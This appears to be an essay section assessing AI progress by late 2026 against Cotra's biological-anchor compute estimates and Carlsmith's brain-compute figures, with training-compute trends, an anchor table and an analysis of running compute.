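AI systems can now do some long professional tasks, but they cannot yet replace a skilled employee. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, systems tested by the AI evaluator METR could do tasks that take people hours and were close to managing a full day's work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Crox's most aggressive scenario, in which AI could do every task by the end of 2026, has failed.

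#### Training compute

The leading companies do not publish their training compute, so a comparison with Cotra's anchors has to rely on trends. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest runs have grown 3.6 times a year since then, they now take about 2 × 10²⁷. Data centres have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Including the gain from algorithms since 2020, the estimate for the largest runs becomes about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP of effective compute. Starting from GPT-3 and assuming that effective compute grows 10.7 times a year gives 5 × 10²⁹. The table uses 10³⁰, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and assumes that growth continues at the same rate.

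| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Compared with late 2026 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | Passed, by 100 times | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 10 times away | Around the end of 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3,000 times away | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30,000 times away | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 10⁸ times away | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹¹ times away | 2037 |

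On Cotra's own trends, effective compute would have reached 10³⁰ FLOP only in about 2032.

The later dates in the table are doubtful. Crox expects serious obstacles at 10²⁹ to 10³¹ physical FLOP, from shortages of energy, chips and data and from delays in moving data within data centres. Even with 10³¹ physical FLOP, algorithms would have to be 3,000 times better than in 2020 to reach the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra assumed that for this anchor they could improve by a factor of at most 1,000, and at a threefold improvement each year they have already reached that limit. If the limit is real, the rest has to come from more physical compute, which moves the date from 2031 to about 2035 even if nothing slows the growth of physical compute.

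The lifetime anchor has done badly. Effective compute passed its median estimate around 2025, but the systems trained since then are not transformative in Cotra's sense. However, she gave the anchor only 5 per cent of the weight, and its range is wide enough that the true requirement could still lie within it.

Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of human-level AI. But Cotra's horizon is a delay in training, and a model can later perform tasks that take much longer than that delay. Effective compute has not quite reached that anchor's median. If models can do hours-long tasks at 10³⁰ FLOP, training with short horizons may be enough for more than she expected.

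#### Running compute

Frontier models probably run on less computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Their sizes are secret, but Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters. A model of this type performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so at 100 tokens a second Llama needs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a twelfth of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. A model ten times as large would come close to his figure.

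Carlsmith claims that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough with the right software. The remaining failures of AI systems do not refute this, because those systems may lack the right software. If a model using 10¹⁴ FLOP/s does a task as well as a professional and at least as quickly, then that task does not need 10¹⁷, however much computation goes on in the professional's brain. Such successes weaken the case for very high estimates of what cognitive work requires, at least for tasks that people do on a computer. They do not show how much computing power a machine would need for the projects that AI still fails.

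#### What an arrival date would reveal

The arrival of transformative AI would not settle how many FLOP/s match the brain either. If it came in mid-2030, effective compute on present trends would be about 4 × 10³³ FLOP. Assuming Cotra's medium-horizon anchor were otherwise correct, that date would imply a brain estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The short-horizon anchor would imply 3 × 10¹⁶, and the long-horizon anchor 4 × 10¹². The same date would be compatible with nearly all of Carlsmith's range, because an error in the horizon can cancel an error in the brain estimate.
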